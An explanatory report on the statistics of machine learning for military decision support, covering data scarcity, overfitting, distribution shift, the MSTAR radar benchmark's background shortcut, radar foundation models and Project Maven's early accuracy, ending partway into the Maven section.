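# Data scarcity, overfitting and continual validation in machine learning for military decisions

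## Learning from examples, overfitting and validation

A military decision support system is software that gives a commander or analyst information, predictions or recommended actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how the early ones relied on intricate decision trees that specialists wrote from their own knowledge. Machine learning has replaced much of that manual work. Developers now collect examples with known answers, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the answers. The rule may capture something no specialist would have thought to write down, but it may also capture accidental features of those particular examples.

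The US military already uses these systems in operations. Its Maven Smart System, which combines many data feeds and applies AI tools to them, had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command held licences for it by early 2026, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026). One Army corps used it to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. In the war on Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways identify a gap in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which does not cover software of this kind.

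*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell et al., 2024) sorts decision-support tasks into three types. Situational awareness includes mapping friendly and enemy forces and spotting odd ship movements. Planning and execution includes resupply, matching weapons to targets, and generating courses of action, which are candidate plans for who does what, where, when and with which means. Prediction ranges from the maintenance an engine will need to the likelihood of a war. Commercial products often combine all three types, but the distinction still matters because it is much easier to check a claim about where a tank is now than one about what its crew will do next week.

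To judge whether a system suits a job, Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders ask about its scope, its data, and how people work with it. They should first ask whether anyone has clearly said what the system is and is not for. Testers can cover the scope of a tool that computes what a sniper can see from a given point, but not that of a chatbot sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy". The data question is whether the training examples support the system's conclusions. The question of how people work with the system includes automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgement, and the tendency of language models to invent reasons for their recommendations. It also includes how results are worded. Probasco and colleagues prefer a display reporting that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators to one that gives a 90% chance of an uprising, because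 the first tells the user what the number is based on.

### Why war yields few examples

Data scarcity means having too few relevant, correctly labelled examples to learn a pattern or to test whether a model has learned it. Weather forecasters measure the same atmosphere every day and know the physics that drives it. Probasco and colleagues point out that uprisings, by contrast, number in the hundreds at most. Large battles are also rare, and the weapons, ground and commanders differ each time.

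Armed forces hide their most valuable equipment, which is often also their rarest, and some are good at deception, so a collection of sightings over-represents whatever the enemy failed to conceal. Data on one's own forces is also incomplete. Units with poor communications report little, while one busy sensor can send so much data that its own small area looks like the whole front. Labels, the right answers attached to the examples, can be hard to obtain too. Sometimes only the enemy knows the right answer, sometimes an analyst inferred it from other intelligence that may be wrong, and sometimes secrecy rules keep it from the people building the model. Even routine logistics data can be out of reach. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of what a resupply or air-planning tool would need sits with individual units, in slides and home-made spreadsheets.

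A Dutch experiment measured how a detector's performance changed with the number of training photographs. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find and name 15 types of military vehicle, including the Leopard tank and the BTR-80 troop carrier. Access to operational imagery is often restricted, and the team used 959 photographs collected from the web. The detector scored 62.9 with 8 training photographs per type and 83.1 with 24, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines finding the vehicles and naming them correctly.

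The team also tried synthetic data, meaning training examples that come from a simulation or generative model rather than a real sensor. A detector trained only on images rendered from 3D models scored 26.6 on the real photographs. Synthetic images helped a good deal when mixed with real ones, and the best mixture with 8 real photographs per type scored 82.7. Adding 16 more real photographs per type, without synthetic data, achieved roughly the same score.

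### Training error and error on new cases

In the standard account of learning from examples, which Seldin (2025) sets out in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, an algorithm uses a training set of labelled examples to choose from a set of candidate rules. A rule's training error is the share of those examples it gets wrong. The user cares about the rule's error on new cases, which nobody can observe directly. The chosen rule's training error tends to be lower than its error on new cases, because the algorithm chose it for doing well on the training examples.

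The nearest-neighbour rule labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar training example. Its error on the training set is zero unless identical examples have different labels, because every example is its own nearest neighbour. This training error therefore gives no information about how well the rule will label new cases.

Seldin compares the process to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good archer, but also more likely to contain a poor one who hits the bullseye by luck and is chosen.

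The usual remedy is to hold some examples back from training. Developers fit candidate models on the training set, compare them on a validation set, and test the best one once on a held-out test set that they have not used to make any choices. The Dutch team divided its photographs into 360 for training, 150 for validation and 449 for testing. If information from the test cases reaches the model during training, known as data leakage, the test score will be too high.

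If a team tests one model, dislikes the score, tries another kind of model and keeps whichever does better on the same test set, it has used that set to select the model, so the winner's score is biased. Suppose 20 models are each truly right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. If all of them are tested on the same 50 images, the best will typically score about 90%. Seldin advises keeping fresh data locked away until the final evaluation. When examples are dated, it can also make sense to train on the earlier ones and test on the later ones, which gives some idea of how performance changes over time.

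### Ten images and a thousand features

Overfitting, which happens easily, means learning accidental features of the training examples, so that the model is less accurate on new cases.

In a simple example, 10 vehicle images, 5 of tanks and 5 of trucks, are each described by 1,000 yes/no features that have nothing to do with the vehicle, such as whether the file size is an even number. The example treats each feature's value for each image as an independent fair coin toss. A feature separates the classes perfectly if it is "yes" for every tank and "no" for every truck, or the other way round. These are 2 of the 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible patterns, so each feature has a 1/512 chance of being a perfect separator. Among 1,000 features, the expected number of perfect separators is 1,000/512, or about two, and the chance of at least one is about 86%.

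An algorithm that searches for the best single feature will therefore probably find one that classifies every training image correctly but is right only half the time on new images.

With 20 images, 10 of each class, the probability that a given feature separates the classes perfectly by chance drops to 2/2<sup>20</sup>, or 1 in 524,288, and the expected number of perfect separators among the 1,000 features falls to about 0.002. Each extra image halves that expected number, so about ten more images offset a thousandfold increase in features. But a photograph contains vastly more than 1,000 features if combinations of pixels are counted, and ten extra images of a rare enemy vehicle may not exist. A held-out test would also expose a chance separator, since a coin-toss feature classifies ten new images correctly only once in 1,024 tries.

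### What a generalisation bound promises

Statisticians have turned this reasoning into a general guarantee. Let there be M candidate rules and n training examples. For a rule h, write $\hat{L}(h)$ for its error on the examples and $L(h)$ for its error on new cases. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the M rules satisfies

$$L(h) \le \hat{L}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

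For a single rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that its error on the examples is at least ε below its true error by $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With M rules, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most $Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root.

In the ten-image example M is 2,000, because each feature can point either way. With δ at 0.05, the square root is 0.73 for 10 images, so a perfect training score guarantees only that the true error is below 73%, a limit worse than guessing. For 20 images the square root is still 0.51. The bound looks pessimistic beside the 0.002 just calculated because it also covers features that are poor but not worthless. A feature that is wrong 30% of the time gets 20 images all right about once in 1,250 tries, so in a pool of 1,000 such features a perfect score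 would not be surprising. At 1,000 images the margin shrinks to about 7 percentage points.

The guarantee holds only if the list of candidate rules is settled before anyone looks at the data. The examples must also be independent of one another, so 50 video frames of one parked truck do not count as 50 examples. Above all, future cases must come from the same source as the past ones, with the same mixture of vehicles, terrain, weather and sensors. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) likens this last condition to assuming the "uniformity of nature", and adds that how well the theory applies to a problem depends on how plausible the condition is there. It is quite plausible for handwritten digits but doubtful from the start for an opponent who moves, repaints and disguises vehicles, and collecting more past examples does not make it more plausible.

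### Large models that fit perfectly and still work

A model with zero training error has not necessarily overfitted, although textbooks used to say roughly that it had. Very large neural networks can fit their training data exactly and still predict well, as Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. In a well-known experiment from 2016, image-recognition networks could memorise photographs with random labels, yet networks of the same kind did well on new photographs when trained with real labels.

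A related pattern is double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new cases first falls, then rises as it begins to overfit, and then falls again once the model is big enough to fit every training example. Wilson argues that beyond this point many parameter settings fit perfectly, so they can't be told apart by training error. Simple solutions take up more of the available space in larger models, so training is more likely to land on one. The mathematics needs only a modest change to reflect this, replacing ln M, which treats all rules alike, with a penalty that is smaller for simpler rules. One bound of this kind caps the error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6% on a standard photograph benchmark, with 95% confidence. Other researchers maintain that double descent still calls for new theory, though nobody disputes that it occurs.

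The term "overfitting" is therefore used in different ways. *Deep learning* (2021), a statistical review, uses it to mean only a close fit to the training data, and calls it benign when predictions stay good, while the common usage includes the poor predictions. Under either definition, a perfect training fit does not by itself prove that a military model has failed. The model has to be tested on new cases, and the bounds that apply to large models still assume that those cases come from the same source as the training data.

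### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. It is called drift when it develops over time after the model enters service. The main types of distribution shift differ in what changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Probasco and colleagues illustrate it with overhead images of Houston, Russia and Germany from research on finding flooded buildings. The definition of a flooded house is the same in all three places, but the landscapes look so different that a model trained on Houston might well do badly elsewhere.

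Label shift is a change in how common each class is. A model trained on equal numbers of tanks and trucks may go to a sector where trucks outnumber tanks a hundred to one. Each class looks as it did before, and the model misclassifies each at the same rate as before, but most of the vehicles it labels as tanks may now be trucks.

In concept shift, the same input comes to mean something else. If an enemy starts moving ammunition in civilian pickups, an image that would once have been correctly classified as harmless may now show an ammunition transport. Opponents have good reason to cause this kind of shift deliberately. *Brookings' Artificial intelligence in war* argues that if AI becomes good at predicting the solution to a problem, a savvy adversary will try to change the problem. Real cases often combine all three kinds of shift. When the COVID pandemic changed people's habits in 2020,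 models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail, even though nobody was trying to fool them.

A held-out test set does not reveal any of this if it comes from the same source as the training set. In the Dutch vehicle photographs, both the training and test images came from the web and most are close-ups, so 83.1 is a score for web close-ups. Fokkinga and colleagues note that smaller and more distant vehicles are probably more relevant to military use. They also found that a detector trained only on synthetic images did slightly worse in the 24-photograph setting when those images had more varied viewpoints, scoring 55.8 against 57.7. They suggest this is probably because the less varied images happened to resemble the frontal, close-range pictures in the test set. If so, the detector scored higher for having trained on a narrow range of viewpoints,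 which would hurt its performance in the field.

### How many test cases an accuracy claim needs

Even when the test cases do come from the right source, there have to be enough of them. If a model gets a share p of n independent test cases right, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the true accuracy lies within about two standard errors of the measured one 95% of the time. For very small samples or shares near 100% this is only a rough guide.

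A perfect score needs separate treatment because the formula then gives a standard error of zero. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives e ≈ 3/n, so after zero errors in n trials, the true error rate could still be up to about 3/n at 95% confidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a bound of (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n for error-free rules, where M is the number of candidate rules and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With one rule and δ = 0.05, this bound is also about 3/n, since ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3. With more candidates, the ln M term accounts for having chosen the rule on the same data. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) similarly cautions that the single-rule version of the Hoeffding bound is not automatically a guarantee when the same sample was used to fit and evaluate the model.

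| Test cases | Margin around a measured 90% accuracy | Error rate still possible after zero errors |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | ±13 points | 14% |
| 50 | ±8 points | 6% |
| 449 | ±3 points | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | ±1 point | 0.1% |

The upper three rows match the Dutch test set, which has 21 to 50 images of each vehicle type and 449 in all. It can support a statement about vehicles in general to within a few points. It cannot show that the detector tells one particular type from the others 95% of the time rather than 85%, and for a commander worried about a specific vehicle that may be the question. The published score of 83.1 carries a standard deviation of 0.5, which could give an impression of greater precision. That figure describes how much the score varied over three training runs, all measured on the same 449 images, and leaves out the luck of which images were in the set. (The score is also not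 a simple share of correct answers, so the table applies to it only by analogy.)

Rare events make validation harder, because every case kept for testing is one fewer to learn from. With 300 known uprisings, a developer might hold back 100. A model that catches 80 of them has a measured detection rate of 80%, give or take 8 percentage points. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that future uprisings will differ from those in the test set. The number of cases also matters for the display that Probasco and colleagues prefer, which shows that unrest followed in 90% of past cases. If that figure comes from 270 cases out of 300, it is a fairly reliable description of the past, but if it comes from 9 out of 10, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

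## The MSTAR benchmark of radar vehicle images

Much of the public research on machine recognition of military vehicles uses one set of radar images from the 1990s. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory released it under the name MSTAR, short for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies in the field still relied on it. Neural networks now identify about 99% of its test vehicles correctly. They can also identify almost three-quarters of them when the vehicle itself has been blanked out of the image.

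### Ten vehicles seen by radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite, and a computer combines the echoes from many positions along the path into one image. SAR works at night and through cloud. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explains that each pixel holds the strength of an echo and some timing information, and that researchers can drop the timing to leave a greyscale image. A tank appears in this image as a cluster of bright dots with a dark shadow behind it, where the beam could not reach. The speckled return from the ground surrounds both, and radar engineers call it clutter.

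For MSTAR, Sandia National Laboratories flew a radar that could resolve details about 30 centimetres across. It imaged ten types of vehicle from nearly every compass direction: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 armoured vehicles, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Liu and colleagues count 14,557 images, each a small crop centred on the vehicle.

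Researchers usually train on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on images taken at 15°. The depression angle is how steeply the radar looks down from the horizontal. The version of this split in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) has 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images. Accuracy on this split has been near 99% for several years, and *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025) reported 100% for one network.

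The 3,203 test images are far from independent, so the margin of error around a 99% score is wider than the roughly one-third of a percentage point that independent images would give. Two images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates, and the standard test mostly uses the same individual vehicles as the training set, in the same configuration, according to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023). A network that scores 99% has therefore recognised a small number of particular vehicles from a viewpoint 2° away from the one it trained on.

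### Recognising the grass

A network may be able to classify MSTAR images without using the vehicles at all. Shaya set the central 96 × 96 pixels of every 128 × 128 image to zero, leaving a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground, and then trained and tested a modern network on these frames. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Blanking only the central 64 × 64 pixels raised accuracy slightly, to 74.9%, so the clue is spread through the ground rather than concentrated beside the vehicle.

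The likely reason is that each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground, and the radar imaged it there for both the training and test sets. All the scenes are flat grassland, but *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the height, density and wetness of grass change its echo. (ATR stands for automatic target recognition.) This explanation is an inference, because the details of the data collection that could confirm it are not public.

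Radar specialists have known about the problem for two decades. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues, who showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by using clutter common to the training and test images, and who warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions. In 2018 Zhou and co-authors trained a network on clutter alone, and its accuracy was more than 40%. In 2021 Belloni and co-authors tested an already trained network on images with parts removed. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 27% without the vehicle and to 33% without the clutter. When Geng and co-authors swapped the clutter in the test images for other clutter, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

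Training a network on the background alone shows how much information about the class the background contains. Altering the test images given to a trained network shows how much it depends on each part of the image, though images with a hole in them are also unlike those it was trained on, which may account for some of the fall to 33%. The swapped clutter is better evidence of this dependence because the altered images still look like radar images. Shaya also trained a network on the vehicle alone, and it scored 98.5%. The vehicle therefore carries enough information for a high score, but nothing in ordinary training makes a network use only the vehicle.

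Li and colleagues put a number on the dependence. They divided each image into target, shadow and clutter, and used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out the winnings of a team. Let v(A) be the network's score for the correct class when it sees only the regions in A, with faint noise in place of the rest. For clutter C, target T and shadow S, the clutter's contribution is

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}[v(C)-v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{6}[v(CT)-v(T)] + \tfrac{1}{6}[v(CS)-v(S)] + \tfrac{1}{3}[v(CTS)-v(TS)].$$

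This is the average gain from adding the clutter, over every order in which the three regions could be added. Across eight networks, clutter's share of the total ranged from 27% to 50%. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the largest clutter share and drew only 27% of its total from the vehicle. It also had the highest test accuracy of the eight, at 98.2%, so choosing by test accuracy would have selected the network that relied most on clutter.

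The clutter's brightness is part of the clue to a vehicle's class, because the ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness differs between classes but hardly changes between the training and test sets. Li and colleagues randomly rescaled the clutter's brightness so that every class covered the same range of ratios. The clutter then contributed a smaller share to the networks' classifications, but the networks with the most parameters still used it, apparently through the texture of the ground.

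Researchers call this shortcut learning. A network uses whatever cue separates the classes most easily, even if the cue is unrelated to the object. Unlike ordinary overfitting, a shortcut does not show up on a held-out test set where the same cue works.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

A well-known story describes the same failure. In a common version, the US Army wants a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of trees with tanks and 100 of trees without, train the network on half of them, and find that it classifies the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. Someone eventually notices that the researchers took all the tank photographs on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

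Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, looked for the source of the tank story and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the incident probably never happened. Versions of the story differ in nearly every detail, including the decade, the country, the number of photographs and whether the photographs differed in clouds, shadows, time of day or film development. One person remembered hearing a version in 1984 that was about pigeons. The citations go back no further than the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who told the story in the early 1990s.

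Branwen did find a plausible origin for the story. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles in about 1963 on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. The talk may have concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a 1964 paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Their method reduced images to outlines, which would have removed most differences in overall brightness. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

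Branwen accepts that biased datasets exist but thinks the story exaggerates the danger. Modern developers normalise brightness, randomly alter their training images, and usually start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs, which makes a pure brightness detector unlikely. If the problem were common and serious, he argues, people could cite real examples instead of a fiction from the 1960s.

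MSTAR is a real example, but of a flawed benchmark rather than a system that failed in the field. It also shows the limits of those safeguards. Shaya's network had first trained on ordinary photographs, and Shaya adjusted the contrast of every image and randomly flipped and shifted the training images, yet the network still reached 73.3% accuracy from the frame of ground. Branwen's best argument is that a large collection of images from many photographers contains few shortcuts that work across all of it. That argument hardly applies to MSTAR, which has ten vehicle types and one radar, with most of the public images coming from a single site.

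### What happens on new ground

MSTAR covers too few settings to show how much the shortcut would hurt performance in new ones. This can be measured with ATRNet-STAR, a dataset that Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology made by flying radars over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. They report 194,324 images, though Shaya notes that this counts every image twice, in two coordinate systems.

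In one of MSTAR's official tests, networks are trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. A network given only the background scored 75.6% and 6.9%. A network given only a square around the vehicle scored 30.8% on the new scenes, 8 points higher than with the whole image, so the background lowered accuracy there.

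The background is clearly only part of the problem, since 30.8% is still a very poor score. The square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fills a box of about 45 by 45, so roughly two-thirds of the square was still ground. Vehicles may also produce different radar images among walls and trees. Shaya's experiment doesn't separate these effects.

### Altering and pasting images

The obvious remedy is to collect more varied images, but that means flying a radar over the right vehicles in the right places. The cheapest substitute is augmentation, which makes altered copies of the training images by flipping them, shifting them or adding noise. Changing the ground around the vehicles is the useful alteration when a model relies on the background as a shortcut. Li and colleagues did a mild form of this by rescaling the clutter, and other researchers have pasted vehicles onto different clutter.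 MSTAR includes 100 large images of ground without vehicles that can be used for this, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024).

Pasting vehicles into backgrounds can create another shortcut if the network learns to detect the edges of the pasted image. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) describes a test for this. The team trained detectors on simulated vehicles and tested them on real MSTAR vehicles pasted into real backgrounds. They also pasted in simulated houses and trees as decoys. The detectors did not mistake the decoys for vehicles, and accuracy on real measurements was almost 90%.

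Augmentation only covers the variations a developer thinks of, and it adds no new vehicles. A hundred altered images of one T-72 will not teach a network what a T-72 looks like with extra armour or fuel drums.

### Pretraining and learning from a few examples

Transfer learning starts with a network already trained on a large set of other images, so the scarce images are needed only to adjust it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, pretraining ConvNeXt-Tiny on ordinary photographs raised its test accuracy on MSTAR from 55% to 98%. Pretraining also reduced the network's use of clutter, but half its score still came from clutter.

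Developers train a foundation model on a very large unlabelled collection, for instance by having it fill in hidden parts of images, and then adapt it to many tasks. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a foundation model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, hoping it would rely more on the vehicle. It matched the photograph-trained network on whole MSTAR images, at 99.1%, but scored higher with the vehicle removed, at 79.2% against 73.3%. Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that a model learns a great deal about the texture of terrain by filling in hidden patches of radar images.

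The most direct evidence on scarcity comes from few-shot tests, in which a model gets only a few labelled examples per class. Inkawhich, at the Air Force Research Laboratory, ran them on the 40 civilian vehicle types with three versions of DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on web images. Adapted with 10 labelled radar images per type, the original version scored 14.8%. Further pretraining on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images from other collections raised the score to 22.1%, and adding unlabelled images from the same Chinese collection raised it to 51.7%. With 100 labelled images per type, the three versions scored 61.5%, 60.5% and 82.7%. Pretraining on the other radar collections therefore no longer helped, but adding unlabelled images from the same collection still made a large difference.

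That is fairly encouraging for a military user, because a force may hold plenty of radar images of an area without knowing what is in them. But the few-shot test images came from the same scenes as the training images, so some of the gain may come from training on the same ground. The same doubt applies to *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), which reports a model that reached 93.4% on MSTAR from a single labelled example per class, because the model's pretraining data included about 12,000 unlabelled MSTAR images.

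### Simulated vehicles

If the enemy vehicle is unavailable, a developer can build a computer model of it and calculate the image a radar would produce. The Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, the Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment, to study how well this works. The dataset has 1,345 pairs of images, one real and one simulated from the same angle, of ten vehicle types that only partly overlap with MSTAR's. In the hardest version of the experiment, networks train only on the simulated images and are tested only on the real ones.

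Inkawhich and co-authors first tackled this problem by combining several published methods for improving generalisation. Inkawhich's 2025 study then tried foundation models. The unmodified DINOv2 separated simulated images from real ones but largely failed to distinguish vehicle types, and giving each real image the label of its most similar simulated image was correct only 20.6% of the time. Adapting the model to the simulated images raised this to 58.8%. A version with further radar pretraining, on collections that did not include SAMPLE, reached 72.4%. SARATR-X did best, at 89.0%, although the collection it was trained on included SAMPLE and MSTAR images.

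Even these scores probably overstate how well simulated images would work in practice. SAMPLE's makers used detailed records of the real vehicles to match the computer models to them. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) considers this favourable situation unlikely in operations, where the vehicle may differ considerably from the model. SAMPLE's makers also shifted the real images so that the vehicles lined up exactly with the simulated ones. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls this unrealistic because it requires a real and a simulated image from the same angle, and there is little need for the simulated image when the real one is available.

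Results are lower without such help. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) cites an accuracy of almost 71% on MSTAR for networks trained only on images from the MOCEM simulator. It also cites almost 95% for a method that uses a second network to make simulated images look more like real ones, but training that second network requires real images.

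### Radar foundation models in 2025 and 2026

Recent foundation models are tested on new scenes and new radar bands, mostly with ATRNet-STAR. The latest is XuanJian-DINOSAR, which Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) pretrained on 367,285 radar images. In the table, "new band" means training on one radar frequency and testing on a higher one, and "new angle" means training at a depression angle of 15° and testing at 30° to 60°. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

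| Model | Unlabelled test images in pretraining | New scenes | New band | New angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X, as adapted by Inkawhich | No | 21.6% | 95.9% | 45.1% |
| Inkawhich's DINOv2, other radar collections only | No | 25.2% | 97.0% | 46.7% |
| Inkawhich's DINOv2, with ATRNet-STAR images | Yes | 47.6% | 97.6% | 63.8% |
| XuanJian-DINOSAR | Apparently | 48.3% | 98.4% | 71.3% |

Inkawhich pretrained the stronger DINOv2 on the training set of a different ATRNet-STAR split, and acknowledges that this set contains images from the new-scene test. Since that split assigned 70% of all images to training at random, the model had probably seen about 70% of the "new" scenes' images, without their labels. Inkawhich argues that this is fair if the paper discloses it, because it imitates a user who can adapt a model to the images that need classifying. Wu and colleagues write that they kept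 test images out of pretraining, but the data they list include all 68,091 images in the same training set.

The best evidence suggests a score of about 25% on ground absent from the training images. Scores near 48% require unlabelled images of that ground. Wu and colleagues name the change of scene as the largest remaining source of error. The high scores on a new radar band are weaker evidence than they look, because the vehicles come from the same collection. None of these figures measures performance when both the radar and the country are new.

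Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, reviewed 115 foundation models relevant to radar images and warned that this kind of overlap can also affect tests of the radar-specific models. They found that large, well-labelled public radar datasets remain scarce. Their performance ratings rely on results from the original papers, so any inflation in those results carries over to the ratings.

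### From a benchmark score to a fielded system

A low score on MSTAR can rule out a method without a field trial. The unmodified DINOv2, for example, gets only 64.5% by matching each test image to its most similar training image, which is enough to show that this method is not ready. A high score is much weaker evidence that a method is ready, because every MSTAR test image contains one of ten known vehicles, already located and centred, but a radar operator in the field has to search wide areas that are mostly empty and may hold uncatalogued vehicles.

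Shaya recommends that researchers publish the background-only and vehicle-only scores next to the main one, which takes two extra training runs. They should also report the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, which is 2° in the standard MSTAR test. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy on the civilian vehicles was 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

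Real collections of reference images are also uneven. They cover some vehicles from every angle and others from only a few, and the rare enemy vehicle is likely to be among the latter. Shaya imitated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of the other ten types at 15° only. At 60°, the network identified the ten types correctly just 9.0% of the time. The figure was 22.4% when all 40 types lacked images at 60°, so adding 60° images of the other 30 types reduced accuracy on these ten. The network assigned 89.5% of their 60° images to one of the 30 well-covered types, apparently because it had learned to associate the steep view with those vehicles.

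An analyst using such a system would see it do fairly well on most vehicles at 60° (68.6%), with no hint that a particular answer was wrong. As a simple precaution, Shaya proposes using the recorded angle of each radar image. Software can compare it with the angle of the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle and pass the case to a person when the gap is large. There is no such record of how unfamiliar the ground is, and finding that out takes labelled images from the place where the system will be used.

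## Project Maven and an Air Force missile detector

In December 2017, software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's first use of deep learning in a combat zone, began identifying people, cars and buildings in video from a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. The developers had trained it on thousands of hours of drone video from the region, but the new site looked different. The project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, gave examples in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), such as more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that the training video hadn't shown. A few days into the trial, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time.

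Maven has since become a standard system across the US military, though there is still little public evidence about its accuracy. An experimental Air Force missile detector, which a general described in 2021, failed in a similar way and gave high confidence scores to its wrong answers.

### From drone video to a targeting platform

By 2017, US drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, collected an estimated 700,000 hours of it that year, according to a Modern War Institute article by Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command. That April, Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, launched Project Maven to search such video automatically. According to Allen (2017), AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow task that had plenty of data and in which an occasional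 failure would not be disastrous. Counting cars in drone footage seemed to meet those criteria.

Maven's task expanded over time. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested, and Palantir then built the platform now called the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting, and Maven's developers started training algorithms on satellite images. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used the platform to send Ukraine the locations of possible targets, up to 267 in a day. This history comes from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Manson is also the source of most public figures on Maven's accuracy, so reviews and interviews that repeat those figures do not independently confirm them.

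By 2024, part of the original project was a programme of record, meaning one with its own long-term funding, at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Manson told The Wire China that the Smart System itself was due to gain that status by September 2026. That month the Pentagon's AI chief said the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000, up from 20,000 in 2025, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

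"Maven" now refers to both the algorithms that find objects in images and the platform that combines their output with about 179 data feeds. The published accuracy figures are for the algorithms, while most of the reported gains in speed are for the platform.

### From a labelled image to a detection on a screen

Maven needed video to train its algorithms. Its engineers bought large hard drives, posted them to units in the field and asked for their richest footage. The drives then went to Tampa, Florida, where handlers copied the contents, reviewers picked out usable material, labellers marked it up and handlers copied it again for the laboratory. At any time, 50 or more drives were moving around the world, according to Shultz and Clarke.

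People had marked and named the objects in more than 150,000 images by December 2017, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. Allen explains that it needed so many because altitude, image resolution, viewing angle and the density of objects vary widely in operation. Volunteers from the armed services labelled inconsistently, Manson told The Wire China, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms then took over, with mixed results. Bad labels hurt testing as well as training. If a tenth of the labels in a test set are wrong, even a perfect detector will score only about 90%.

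Once trained on these images, a typical detector takes a new video frame and produces boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers choose a threshold, and the software hides any box that scores below it. A lower threshold shows more real objects but also more false alarms.

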